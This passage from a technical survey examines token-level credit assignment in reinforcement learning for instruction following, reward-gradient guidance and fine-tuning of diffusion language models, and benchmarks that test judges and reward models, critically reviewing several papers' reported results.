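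where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r_{k,t}$ over the tokens of that one response. It then averages over the $n$ constraints and adds half of the average to the ordinary GRPO advantage $\hat A$:

$$\hat A_t=\hat A+0.5\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}A_{k,t}.$$

Suppose a response of 100 tokens is better than average, with a GRPO advantage of 0.58, but contains the forbidden word "ride". The discriminator gives "ride" a relevance of 1 and every other token 0. The standardised value is then −9.95 for "ride" and 0.10 for the rest. With two other constraints that contribute nothing, the final advantage is −1.08 for "ride" and 0.60 for the other tokens. GRPO alone would have given every token an advantage of 0.58, making "ride" more likely too.

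Standardising rewards within one response avoids length bias, because the mean and standard deviation depend only on that response's own tokens. If rewards were standardised over all the tokens of all the responses to a prompt, long responses would have more influence on the mean and standard deviation because they contain more tokens. For example, if a 900-token response has a mean reward of 0.5 and a 100-token response has a mean of −0.5, the joint mean is 0.4, so the short response would be compared with a mean set almost entirely by the long one.

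Standardising within each response scored higher than standardising across responses in 20 of 21 comparisons involving three policies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because standardising across responses also mixes in differences in quality between responses, which the GRPO advantage already covers.

The paper says standardisation cancels the signal when all tokens are equally relevant, but this is true only if the relevances are exactly equal. In a successful response, relevances of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same values that 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would produce. Small errors by the discriminator can therefore become large differences in credit. A lower limit on $\sigma_k$ would prevent this, but the published formula has none, and the paper doesn't discuss the problem.

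### Results on three policies

The researchers compared RTT with GRPO on the same prompts, using both all-or-nothing scoring and the share of constraints satisfied. Each cell shows the percentage of instructions followed completely, with GRPO first and RTT second.

| Policy | Response score | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 83.0 → 85.2 | 33.0 → 34.7 | 74.3 → 76.8 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
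| Qwen3-4B | Share | 84.3 → 85.0 | 32.3 → 34.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 46.0 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All-or-nothing | 79.7 → 82.3 | 32.0 → 32.3 | 69.4 → 71.8 | 32.1 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Share | 78.6 → 81.2 | 28.2 → 32.3 | 66.7 → 69.7 | 30.9 → 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All-or-nothing | 76.2 → 79.5 | 24.2 → 26.2 | 66.8 → 68.6 | 35.3 → 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Share | 68.2 → 74.5 | 23.8 → 25.5 | 56.9 → 66.3 | 36.3 → 37.6 |

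The average gain was 2.50 points for complete instructions and 1.64 points for individual constraints. The largest gains came from the last row, where GRPO became unstable and RTT didn't. Without that row, the average gain for complete instructions is about 2.1 points.

The paper reports no repeated training runs or margins of error. It states that each score averages five completions per prompt, but all 18 IFEval scores for trained models correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 541 prompts. This would be unlikely with averages of five, which suggests one completion per prompt. A score near 80% would then have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of the individual gains could be chance. It is more convincing that RTT was ahead in all 42 comparisons, including those for individual constraints, though all 42 come from only six pairs of training runs.

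To test whether the discriminator's choice of tokens matters, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with other weights.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.40 | 30.95 | 56.08 | 44.31 |
| Random | 70.43 | 32.99 | 61.75 | 46.50 |
| Uniform (GRPO) | 82.99 | 32.99 | 74.25 | 47.29 |
| Discriminator, simple annotation | 85.03 | 30.95 | 75.08 | 46.20 |
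| Discriminator, full annotation | 85.21 | 34.69 | 76.75 | 47.48 |

Random weights reduced the IFEval score to 70.43%, well below the policy's starting score, so putting credit on the wrong words can do more harm than spreading it equally. But random weights also have a different distribution from the discriminator's weights. A better control would have shuffled the discriminator's weights, as Hu and colleagues did when they tested gradient-based credit.

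The table gives less support to the annotation scheme. In the simple version, a language model extracted the relevant passages without first classifying the constraint, and the IFEval score is lower by one prompt in 541. The gap is wider on IFBench, but some of these figures may be copying errors. The random and uniform rows are identical on both IFBench measures, including the one for individual constraints. Four of the seven scores for simple annotation also match those of a different experiment that standardised across responses.

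RTT added only 8.5% to the processor time of reinforcement learning, because the discriminator needs one forward pass per constraint. That figure excludes the work of annotating the examples and training the discriminator. Performance outside instruction following mostly did not decline, though Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

### When no particular word is to blame

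Marking words works well for "ride" because the violation is in one place. The annotation scheme also handles the many constraints whose violations aren't in one place.

| Constraint | Tokens marked if the response meets it | Tokens marked if it breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole text: "use all capital letters" | All | All |
| Something must appear: "start with 'My Answer:'" | The required words | None |
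| Something must be absent: "do not include the word 'ride'" | None | The forbidden word |

If the discriminator marks all of a response's tokens or none of them, standardising leaves no difference between the tokens. An accurate discriminator therefore adds information in only two of the six cases, when a required or a forbidden element is present. In the other four, RTT uses only the GRPO advantage.

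All three constraints in the mortgage example apply to the whole text, because the annotation scheme classifies length limits, capitals and overall tone that way. RTT would therefore be no different from GRPO for that instruction, even if one rude sentence spoiled an otherwise friendly answer.

Some of these cases depend on how the researchers chose to label. In one of their examples, a response in capitals switches to lower case for the words "to symbolize a moment of choice and missed connection". The discriminator marks the whole response, although a program could find the lower-case words exactly. In another, the response has to start with "My Answer:" but starts with "Answer:". The discriminator marks nothing, because the missing word isn't there to mark. But the mistake is at the first token, where the policy should have written "My", and making "Answer" less likely there would help.

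These examples show that a token label can mark different things: the text a reader would cite as evidence for the verdict, the text whose replacement would change the verdict, or the choice the policy should make less often. For "ride", all three are the same token. For the missing "My", there is no evidence to cite, but there is a choice to correct. When a 70-word answer breaks a 50-word limit, no word is better evidence than another and replacing one doesn't change the verdict, so the useful correction is to end the response sooner.

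Marking success is harder still when the instruction is to avoid something. If a story about a bicycle avoids the word "ride", the credit belongs to the places where the policy might have written "ride" but produced another word. The finished text doesn't show where those places are, but the policy's probabilities might.

### Comparing predictions with and without the rubric

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CoRT*, use those probabilities instead of a discriminator. After the policy has written a response, CoRT runs it through the model twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without. For each token it compares the two log-probabilities:

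$$c_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x_{\text{with rubric}},y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x_{\text{without}},y_{<t}).$$

Suppose that without the rule, the policy would write "ride" with probability 0.6 and "pedal" with probability 0.2 at some point in the bicycle story. If the rule removes "ride" and the other probabilities grow in proportion, "pedal" rises to 0.5. Its contrast is $\log(0.5/0.2)=0.92$, so the method can detect a word that the policy chose because of the rule, which a label on the finished text can't do.

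A rule requiring capitals is more difficult. The first capitalised word depends heavily on the rule, but after a dozen of them the model would predict another even without it. The contrast therefore shrinks, although every later word must still follow the rule.

CoRT converts the contrasts into bounded weights and multiplies the GRPO advantage by them. This requires one extra scoring pass, but no token labels or additional generated text. CoRT beat GRPO by an average of 4.4 points across several models and instruction-following benchmarks, and the paper describes it as competitive with methods that learn token relevance.

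Another team's test of CoRT was less favourable. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. CoRT beat ordinary rubric training by an average of 0.4 points over seven benchmarks, but scored 3.9 points lower on one of them, a set of difficult science questions. The tasks differed from those in the original study, and Zhu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but they also identify a limitation in CoRT's design. Its weights are all positive, so CoRT pushes every token in a response in the same direction. If a response is above average overall, CoRT also reinforces the part that broke a criterion.

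This conflict is common. In roughly half of the responses that Zhu and colleagues examined during training, at least one criterion pointed in the opposite direction from the overall advantage. Their method, CoCA, therefore keeps a separate credit for each criterion. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 when response $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar z_j$ is the group average and $s_j$ is the number of points for that criterion, the credit is

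$$A_{ij}=\frac{s_j\,(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)}{\sum_{l:\,s_l>0}s_l}.$$

These credits add up to the response's reward minus the group average. CoCA then spreads each credit over the tokens, giving more to tokens where the policy's predictions change most when that criterion is added to the prompt.

Response A, one of the four mortgage answers from the start, was short and in capitals but unfriendly. With equal points, its credits are 0.083 for length, 0.167 for capitals and −0.167 for friendliness, a total of 0.083. Ordinary training would give that total to every token, including those in "LOOK IT UP YOURSELF." If the answer has 40 tokens and five are in that rude sentence, CoCA might give those five four times the average weight for friendliness and spread the other two credits evenly. Each token in the rude sentence would then get −0.42, and each of the others would get 0.15. CoCA can therefore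 penalize the rude sentence where RTT's labels would not, provided that the policy's predictions change most at those five tokens.

| Method | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 |
| Rubric training with equal credit | 60.3 |
| Imitating the policy's own predictions with the rubric | 50.4 |
| CoRT | 60.7 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| CoCA with shuffled weights | 53.1 |
| CoCA with signed log-probability contrasts | 54.2 |

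Shuffling CoCA's weights brought the score below that of the untrained model, so its benefit depends on giving credit to the right tokens. CoCA normally measures the change in all the policy's predictions at a position, whether the sampled token became more or less likely. In the last row, which is relevant to CoRT's kind of signal, Zhu and colleagues gave more weight only to tokens that the criterion made more likely, and the average fell by 10.3 points. This is probably because a criterion makes the words that violate it less likely, so this version gives those words the least weight when they should get the most.

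The row for imitation shows a related danger. A policy may write better with the rubric in its prompt, but its resulting word-by-word preferences aren't evidence that a given response met or broke a criterion. Zhu and colleagues prove that copying those preferences can lower the expected reward even when the copied model has a higher expected reward.

In *Using Experience Twice*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless add the signed contrast directly to the GRPO advantage, and they get better results than GRPO in a simulated household and an online shop. They multiply the contrast by 0.01, so the advantage of a token that is five times as likely with the rubric rises by only 0.016. This correction may be too small to cause the damage that Zhu and colleagues found. The rubrics in *Using Experience Twice* also describe useful steps in a task, not constraints on text.

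A large contrast can fall on unimportant words. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives less credit to the tokens whose probability changes most when the model has additional information about the outcome, which is the reverse of CoRT. It found that in maths, large changes often fall on wording that could be swapped without affecting the answer, and that giving those tokens less credit improved on GRPO. The two results may be compatible, because the phrasing of a proof doesn't affect its correctness, while instructions often constrain phrasing and layout. With medical rubrics, *CriPO* (2026) found that a similar comparison picked out formatting, connecting words, facts and numbers.

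### Scoring a response as it grows

RED, Li's method from 2024, needs neither a discriminator nor a rubric. It uses an ordinary preference model, which reads from left to right and so can output a score after every token. The reward for a token is the amount by which it changes the score:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

When a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and the answer begins "Yes", most of the reward goes to that first word. The intermediate scores cancel when the token rewards are added, leaving $R(x,y)-R(x,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty response. The second term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

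If each token gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, its total is $R(x,y)-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$. RED therefore uses the score of the text before that token as a baseline. This baseline is useful only if the score of an unfinished response predicts the final score. Preference models learn from complete responses, so they may give a half-written sentence a low score simply because it is unfinished.

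The calculation doesn't require a gradient, so it could also use code that checks each prefix. A program would penalise "ride" at the token where it appears. But with a limit of under 50 words, the whole penalty would fall on the fiftieth word, which is no worse than the 49 before it.

Li tested RED on question answering with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. RED did better than PPO and, by a smaller margin, better than a form of REINFORCE that compares several responses. A competing method that used the preference model's attention to assign credit did worse than PPO. RED did poorly against GRPO in Hu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that its benefits don't carry over to every set-up.

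### Learning from written critiques

In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a critique of a response and lists the good and poor passages that the critique refers to. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to produce both. Tokens in good passages get a reward of +1, those in poor passages −1 and all others 0, and PPO trains the policy on these rewards. The researchers acknowledge that no gradient passes through the text, despite the method's name.

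In RTT, code or a judge determines whether the response succeeded, and the discriminator only locates the relevant tokens. Text2Grad uses one model both to identify faults and to locate them. Wang and colleagues measured how closely this model reproduced GPT-4o's labels.

| Task | Share of tokens marked poor that GPT-4o also marked poor | Share of GPT-4o's poor tokens that the model found |
|---|---|---|
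| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |
| Code | 84% | 71% |

The labels were most accurate for code, where mistakes are easiest to locate. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens that the model marked as poor were poor by GPT-4o's labels, and the model missed most of the tokens that GPT-4o labeled poor. Wang and colleagues argue that false alarms matter more than missed tokens, because a token with no reward goes uncorrected, while a reward with the wrong sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

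The policies improved anyway. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.7% with Text2Grad and 32.4% with PPO. When GPT-4o labelled the passages without first explaining its reasoning, Text2Grad scored 28.6%, lower than PPO. On summaries, labelling about 70% of all tokens gave much worse results than labelling about 30%, because many of the additional labels fell on words such as "the" and "of".

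Omissions cause the same difficulty as in RTT. One critique was that a summary left out a character's fear of having a manuscript rejected. The accompanying list marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, although neither phrase is what the summary left out. Training on these labels would make the policy less likely to mention the author or the editor, but wouldn't directly make it more likely to mention the fear.

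### Token rewards learned from preferences

Several earlier methods produced token-level rewards. *Rubrics to Tokens* cites work by Guo and colleagues (2023), Cao and colleagues (2024) and Yoon and colleagues (2024) that used outside models to annotate passages. Another approach took the rewards from preference training itself. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as a separate decision based on all the text before it. In this view, a model trained with DPO already contains a reward for every token, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely training has made that token. These rewards need no token labels, but they can be misplaced. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a maths example where the rewards emphasise line breaks instead of the dollar amounts that decide whether the answer is right.

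Chen and colleagues therefore train a separate network, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), which gives a score $Z_t$ to each token in context. Its labels are still choices between whole responses. If $\bar Z_a$ is the average token score of the preferred response and $\bar Z_b$ that of the other, the model sets the probability of the observed choice at

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z_a-\bar Z_b)-\gamma\big),$$

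where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Nobody tells the network which token made the difference, but pairs with the same opening give it a clue. It scores a token from the text up to that point, so identical openings get identical scores. If the two responses are equally long, these scores cancel and only the tokens from the first difference onwards affect the loss.

On maths problems, Q-RM raised the average share solved at the first attempt by 5.85 percentage points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE, compared with a reward for the whole response. On one set of school maths problems, it reached its best result in a twelfth of the training steps. The whole-response model could be more accurate at choosing the better of two answers and still train a worse policy, so accuracy on pairs can't be used to judge whether the credit a scorer gives to each token is useful.

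Chen and colleagues also report that Q-RM did better than other reward models on instruction following, but its derivation fits that task less well. To make the loss practical to compute, they assume that the best policy is almost certain of every next token. That is plausible in the middle of a calculation, but a friendly explanation of a mortgage could continue in many equally good ways.

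## Is the gradient easier to use in diffusion language models?

The language models described so far generate text from left to right, so a scorer can't evaluate a whole response until the last token is generated. A diffusion language model starts with a rough draft of the whole response and refines all positions at once over many steps. A developer can score this draft and use the gradient to change it, which makes steering a response easier. The draft helps less with training the model, and the scorer must still be differentiable.

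### How a diffusion model writes

Many diffusion language models are trained on texts in which a random share of the tokens is masked, and they learn to predict the masked tokens. To write a response, the model starts with a row of masks. At each step, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at every masked position, then fills in a few positions, usually those where it is most certain. The filled positions normally stay fixed.

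Another design represents tokens as vectors, adds numerical noise to them, and trains the model to remove it. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) favours working on tokens directly, which avoids having to match denoised vectors to tokens. But this makes reward gradients harder to use, because tokens can't change smoothly the way vectors can.

### Steering a draft in TESS 2

Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *TESS 2*, used a smooth representation. They turned Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model, into a diffusion model by training it on another 45 billion tokens, and then trained it to follow instructions. TESS 2 represents each position as a list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. It starts from random numbers and usually takes 100 steps. At each step it predicts logits $\hat S$ for the whole response, and the guidance method adjusts them:

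$$p=\text{softmax}(\hat S),\qquad c=Ep,\qquad \hat S\leftarrow\hat S+\eta\,\nabla_{\hat S}R(c).$$

Here $E$ is the reward model's embedding table, $c$ contains the averaged embedding at each position, $R$ is the score and $\eta$ sets the guidance strength. The method then adds back less noise than at the previous step, and the model makes a new prediction from the adjusted draft.

The gradient only has to reach the draft's logits, and no random sampling separates them from the score. Guidance doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer who turns it off gets the original model back.

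Tae and colleagues trained the reward model from Mistral-7B too, so it had the same vocabulary as the diffusion model. With $\eta=0.25$, guidance raised the AlpacaEval score by about 3 points, from 63.1. An ordinary Mistral model trained on the same instructions scored 77.1, so guidance closed only a small part of the gap. With much larger values of $\eta$, the responses consisted mostly of dashes, which the reward model still scored highly.

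### Averages or real tokens?

TESS 2 learned to read mixtures of tokens, but its reward model didn't, so the method has the same problem as plain Gumbel-softmax. The alternative is to give the scorer real tokens through the straight-through estimator. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* describes the choice as a trade-off between two errors:

- The vocabulary error is the distance from the scorer's input to the nearest real embedding. Averaging can make it large, while a real token makes it zero.
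- The approximation error is the distance between the scorer's input and the average that carries the gradient. Averaging makes it zero, while a real token can make it large.

Both problems grow when the model is uncertain, because the average then lies far from any one token. The study's method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs. If $\bar e$ is the averaged embedding at a position and $e$ the embedding of a token sampled there, the scorer receives

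$$(1-w)\,\bar e+w\,e,\qquad w=\frac{H(q)}{\log K},\qquad H(q)=-\sum_b q_b\log q_b.$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how uncertain the model is about the token, and $K$ is the vocabulary size. When the model is certain, $w$ is 0 and the scorer receives the average, which is almost a real token in this case. When all tokens are equally likely, $w$ is 1 and the scorer receives the sampled token.

For most positions in between, the formula strongly favours the average. If the model gives "HELLO" and "hi" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and $\log K$ is about 11, so $w$ is only 0.06. The scorer then receives a vector almost halfway between the two words, which is the kind of input that using real tokens was meant to avoid. $w$ reaches one half only when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 245 equally likely tokens. The study argues that EntRGi is strictly better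 than using real tokens at every level of uncertainty, but the formula reduces one error by increasing the other, and only experiments can show whether that is worthwhile.

Sampled tokens can also distort the score, because the method draws the token for each masked position separately. If the model gives similar probabilities to "thank you" and "no problem", the draft may contain "thank problem". The scorer then rates a phrase that the finished response would probably not include.

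The researchers tested the methods on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork preference model as the scorer. They took 320 prompts from each of three collections, and Dream generated four responses of up to 128 tokens for each prompt. The guided methods made three gradient updates at every denoising step. LMUnit, a separate 72-billion-parameter judge, rated responses from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and harmlessness. The table averages the results over the three collections. "Reward" is the Skywork score of the best of the four responses. The temperature controls how random the sampling is.

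| Scorer's input | Reward, temperature 0.1 | LMUnit, temperature 0.1 | Reward, temperature 0.7 | LMUnit, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.08 | 3.81 | 3.25 | 4.03 |
| Averages | 2.07 | 3.94 | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| Real tokens | 3.11 | 4.03 | 3.53 | 4.05 |
| EntRGi mixture | 3.23 | 4.07 | 4.02 | 4.09 |

Real tokens did better than averages at the low temperature but worse at the high one. EntRGi had the highest average score at both, so its main advantage may be that a developer doesn't have to choose between them. It beat the better alternative by only 0.04 points or less on LMUnit. At the higher temperature, where all the methods did best, it beat no guidance by only 0.06 points. The study reports a 33% improvement in reward over real tokens, but percentages mean little here because a preference score has no fixed zero.

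The direction of the mixing seems to matter. Reversing it, so that averages were used where the model was uncertain, lowered the mean reward on one collection from 2.20 to 1.79. However, plain averaging scored 2.23 on the same measure. Enlarging the scorer from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised LMUnit ratings by 0.08 points, more than the 0.04 gained by switching from real tokens to EntRGi.

EntRGi can also work when the diffusion model and the scorer have different vocabularies. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, shares only about half its tokens with the Skywork models. The researchers set the embeddings of tokens missing from the scorer's vocabulary to zero, so those tokens received no gradient. Guidance still raised the reward of the best response by 0.6 to 1.1 points over no guidance. An approximate mapping between vocabularies can therefore be enough for steering,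 at least as measured by the scorer itself.

### Is it better to write more responses?

Each gradient update takes a forward and backward pass through the scorer. A developer could use the same time to generate more responses and keep the best. In a speed test on 32 prompts, EntRGi with one update per step took about as long as generating four responses without guidance.

| Method | Best reward, 0.6B scorer | Best reward, 1.7B scorer | Prompts per second |
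|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, no guidance | 1.51 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Best of four, no guidance | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.31 |
| EntRGi, one update | 1.77 | 2.64 | 0.29–0.31 |
| EntRGi, three updates | 2.16 | 2.80 | 0.14–0.16 |

At equal speed, guidance did worse than unguided sampling with the smaller scorer and better with the larger one. Three updates gave higher rewards but took twice as long, and the study doesn't report the best of eight unguided responses, which would take about the same time. Going from two responses to four raised the best reward by about 0.4. If doubling again added slightly less, the best of eight would roughly match EntRGi. Guidance had a clearer advantage in the average response, which matters if the developer can't generate several responses and choose between them.

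*FastGuide* (2026) gives similar results for LLaDA. On one collection of prompts, guidance raised the LMUnit rating from 4.05 to 4.08 but increased the time per generation from 11.8 to 45.3 seconds. Filling in four tokens per step cut the time for guided generation to 11.8 seconds, but the rating fell to 3.78, well below the rating for unguided generation in the same time. FastGuide, which fills in between six and seven tokens per step on average, took 10.3 seconds and scored 4.03, so it removed the extra time but did not clearly improve on the unguided rating.

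### From steering to training

Guidance has to be repeated for every response. Training could make the improvement permanent, but the gradient then has to reach the model's parameters, which affect every denoising step. The tokens chosen at one step are part of the input to the next, so the gradient must again pass through random draws.

Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, dealt with this by using Gumbel-softmax at every step. Their method, DRAKES, gives the scorer real tokens at the end through the straight-through estimator and backpropagates through the denoising steps. It also penalises divergence from the original model. They prove that, with a sufficiently flexible model, the best solution gives each text $x$ a probability proportional to

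$$p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\alpha\big),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model, $r$ the reward and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. An exact policy gradient on the same objective would aim for the same solution.

In practice, passing the gradient through many denoising steps causes problems. DRAKES passes it through only the last part of the process to save memory and keep training stable. In an experiment on regulatory DNA with 128 denoising steps, the gradient usually passed through the last 50. An independent classifier predicted that 92.5% of the resulting sequences had a property expected of active DNA. When the gradient passed through 75 steps, the share fell to 52.8%.

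The only test of DRAKES on language was small. A model with about 130 million parameters wrote 20 tokens at a time. The same toxicity classifier supplied both the reward and the test score. The mean score rose from 7.00 to 10.04, compared with 9.82 for the best method that left the model unchanged. The study reports no measure of whether the text still made sense.

### Why some researchers went back to policy gradients

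In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) object that DRAKES needs a differentiable reward and uses too much memory at scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and recommend methods such as PPO when a differentiable scorer is hard to build. Zekri and Boullé's alternative, SEPO, is a policy-gradient method, so it does not need a differentiable reward.

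On the same DNA task, SEPO reached a predicted activity of 7.55, compared with 5.61 for DRAKES, and 99.5% of its sequences passed the independent classifier. But its three-letter patterns were less like those of natural, highly active DNA, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.89 for DRAKES. SEPO may therefore have scored higher partly because it moved further from natural sequences. In a small language test with 153 prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred SEPO's responses to the original model's in 64% to 76% of cases.

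Policy gradients are also less convenient here than in ordinary language models because they need the probability of the whole response. A left-to-right model gets this by multiplying its token probabilities. *Back on Track* (2026) notes that a diffusion model has no such simple formula, because it can reach the same text through many sequences of steps. The diffu-GRPO method estimates the probability in a single pass. More careful estimates average over several partly masked copies of the response, and *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training must then keep the calculations for all the copies in memory. *SPG* (2025) instead uses a lower bound on the probability of good responses and an upper bound for bad ones. Using policy gradients in place of the scorer's gradient therefore doesn't entirely remove the memory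 problem, and it adds a new source of bias.

A compromise is to use the gradient to produce better training examples. EntRGi calls its version reward guided reinforcement learning (RGRL). The model writes four responses to each prompt, guided by the gradient, and training makes those responses more likely. The gradient changes the responses but never passes through them into the model's parameters, so RGRL avoids the long gradient path in DRAKES.

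After the same number of training steps, RGRL's reward was up to 0.90 points higher than diffu-GRPO's with Dream and up to 0.52 higher with LLaDA, but RGRL was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. The reported rewards appear to come from responses generated during training, when RGRL used guidance, so some of its lead might disappear without guidance. The comparison is also limited because the scores come from the scorer used for training and only diffu-GRPO had a KL penalty.

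### Tests on instructions

None of these experiments measures whether reward gradients help a diffusion model meet individual constraints. The RGRL researchers trained on WildChat-IF, a set of instruction-following prompts, but reported only a general preference score. Some of the prompts for EntRGi gave precise instructions, but the results don't separate them from questions about facts or safety. In one selected example, a user asked for a funny story about a clumsy chimp detective. The chimp showed little clumsiness with real tokens but was clumsy throughout with EntRGi.

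Tae and colleagues ran IFEval only without guidance. TESS 2 scored 30.5%, and a version with a newer Mistral model and newer instruction data scored 54.6%. Running it with guidance would show whether a general preference score makes the draft more or less likely to meet exact requirements.

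## How is a scorer tested before a model is trained on it?

Researchers test a scorer in three ways. They compare its judgments with trusted labels, check whether it assigns token-level credit to the right words, and train a policy on it to see whether the policy follows instructions better. Training takes by far the most resources, so developers would like to predict its result from the other two tests, but those tests predict it only partly.

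### Does the scorer agree with trusted labels?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested scorers on several skills, including following precise instructions. They took 160 requests from real users and added to each a constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each request comes with four responses, only one of which meets the constraint. A scorer succeeds if it gives that response the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

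Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference model with 8 billion parameters, got the best result in the 2025 comparison, 66.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, reached 61.9%. Most of the other leading scorers got between 35% and 55%.

Newer models don't automatically do better. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 rate each response from 1 to 10 without reasoning first, and counted ties for first place as failures. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 34.0% of the precise instructions with one rating per response and on 48.8% with the average of eight. Telling it to focus on explicit constraints made no clear difference (32.1% with one rating). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better one.

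A program can check all of these constraints exactly, so the benchmark mainly shows whether a general scorer notices them. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also covers soft constraints. It has 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. Some instructions belong to longer conversations or include a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instruction to a model. All the responses to a given instruction come from the same model, so they differ less in style. Programs checked some constraints, and 22 college students judged the rest.

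Wen and colleagues count one response as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. If one answer about mortgages is short but rude and another is friendly but too long, the benchmark doesn't rank them, so no one has to decide whether length matters more than tone. Annotators then reviewed each ranked pair and kept 71% of them.

The benchmark tests judges on two tasks. In the first, the judge receives a list of constraints and decides whether the response meets each one. The response's score is the share of constraints the judge marks as met. In the second, the judge scores or compares whole responses without a list. The table shows Kendall's tau for both tasks, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would achieve. It also shows F1 for individual verdicts, which is high only if the judge finds most cases of a given kind and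 raises few false alarms.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Tau with a list of constraints | Tau without a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
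| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | – | 0.13 |

The high F1 for constraints that responses met is misleading. Responses met 74.6% of all constraints, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85 without finding any violations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct does no better. This model also supplied the scores in the checklist experiments described earlier, but there it gave each item 25 ratings from 0 to 100, which should be more reliable than a single yes or no.

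QwQ-32B's tau of 0.36 is also far below the 0.75 that Ren and colleagues found for the same model. Each of their sets contained responses to prompts with more and more constraints, so the responses probably differed more from each other than several answers by one model to one prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt is harder, and it is closer to what a judge has to do in GRPO.

Preference models did poorly. The Skywork model with the best score on precise instructions in *RewardBench 2* has a tau of 0.13 here, which means it puts about 57% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. This is a problem for differentiable rewards, because DATC and much of the work on steering diffusion models take their gradients from Skywork preference models.

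Judges also do better when they reason before answering. When Wen and colleagues turned off reasoning in GLM-4.6, its tau fell from 0.42 to 0.28. A developer who differentiates a judge's probability of "Yes" normally has to use the judge without reasoning, which may make it less accurate.

Judges were better at checking numbers and formats than at assessing style or whether a response suited a social situation. They also did worse when an instruction had more constraints and when a stronger model had written the responses. A judge that is good enough at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves.

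*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests only how well judges check individual constraints, but also measures whether they give the same answer twice. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total, and one response to each instruction, written by a small Qwen model. People labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." The response gets a "yes" for the number of sentences and a "no" for the letter.

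Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%. However, 555 of the 653 labels are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 85.0%, and only three of the eleven configurations beat that. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, is a better measure. Always answering "yes" would score 0.31, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.64. Judges were worst at recognising partial success, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial". The benchmark has only 33 "partial" and 65 "no" labels, so small differences between judges mean little.

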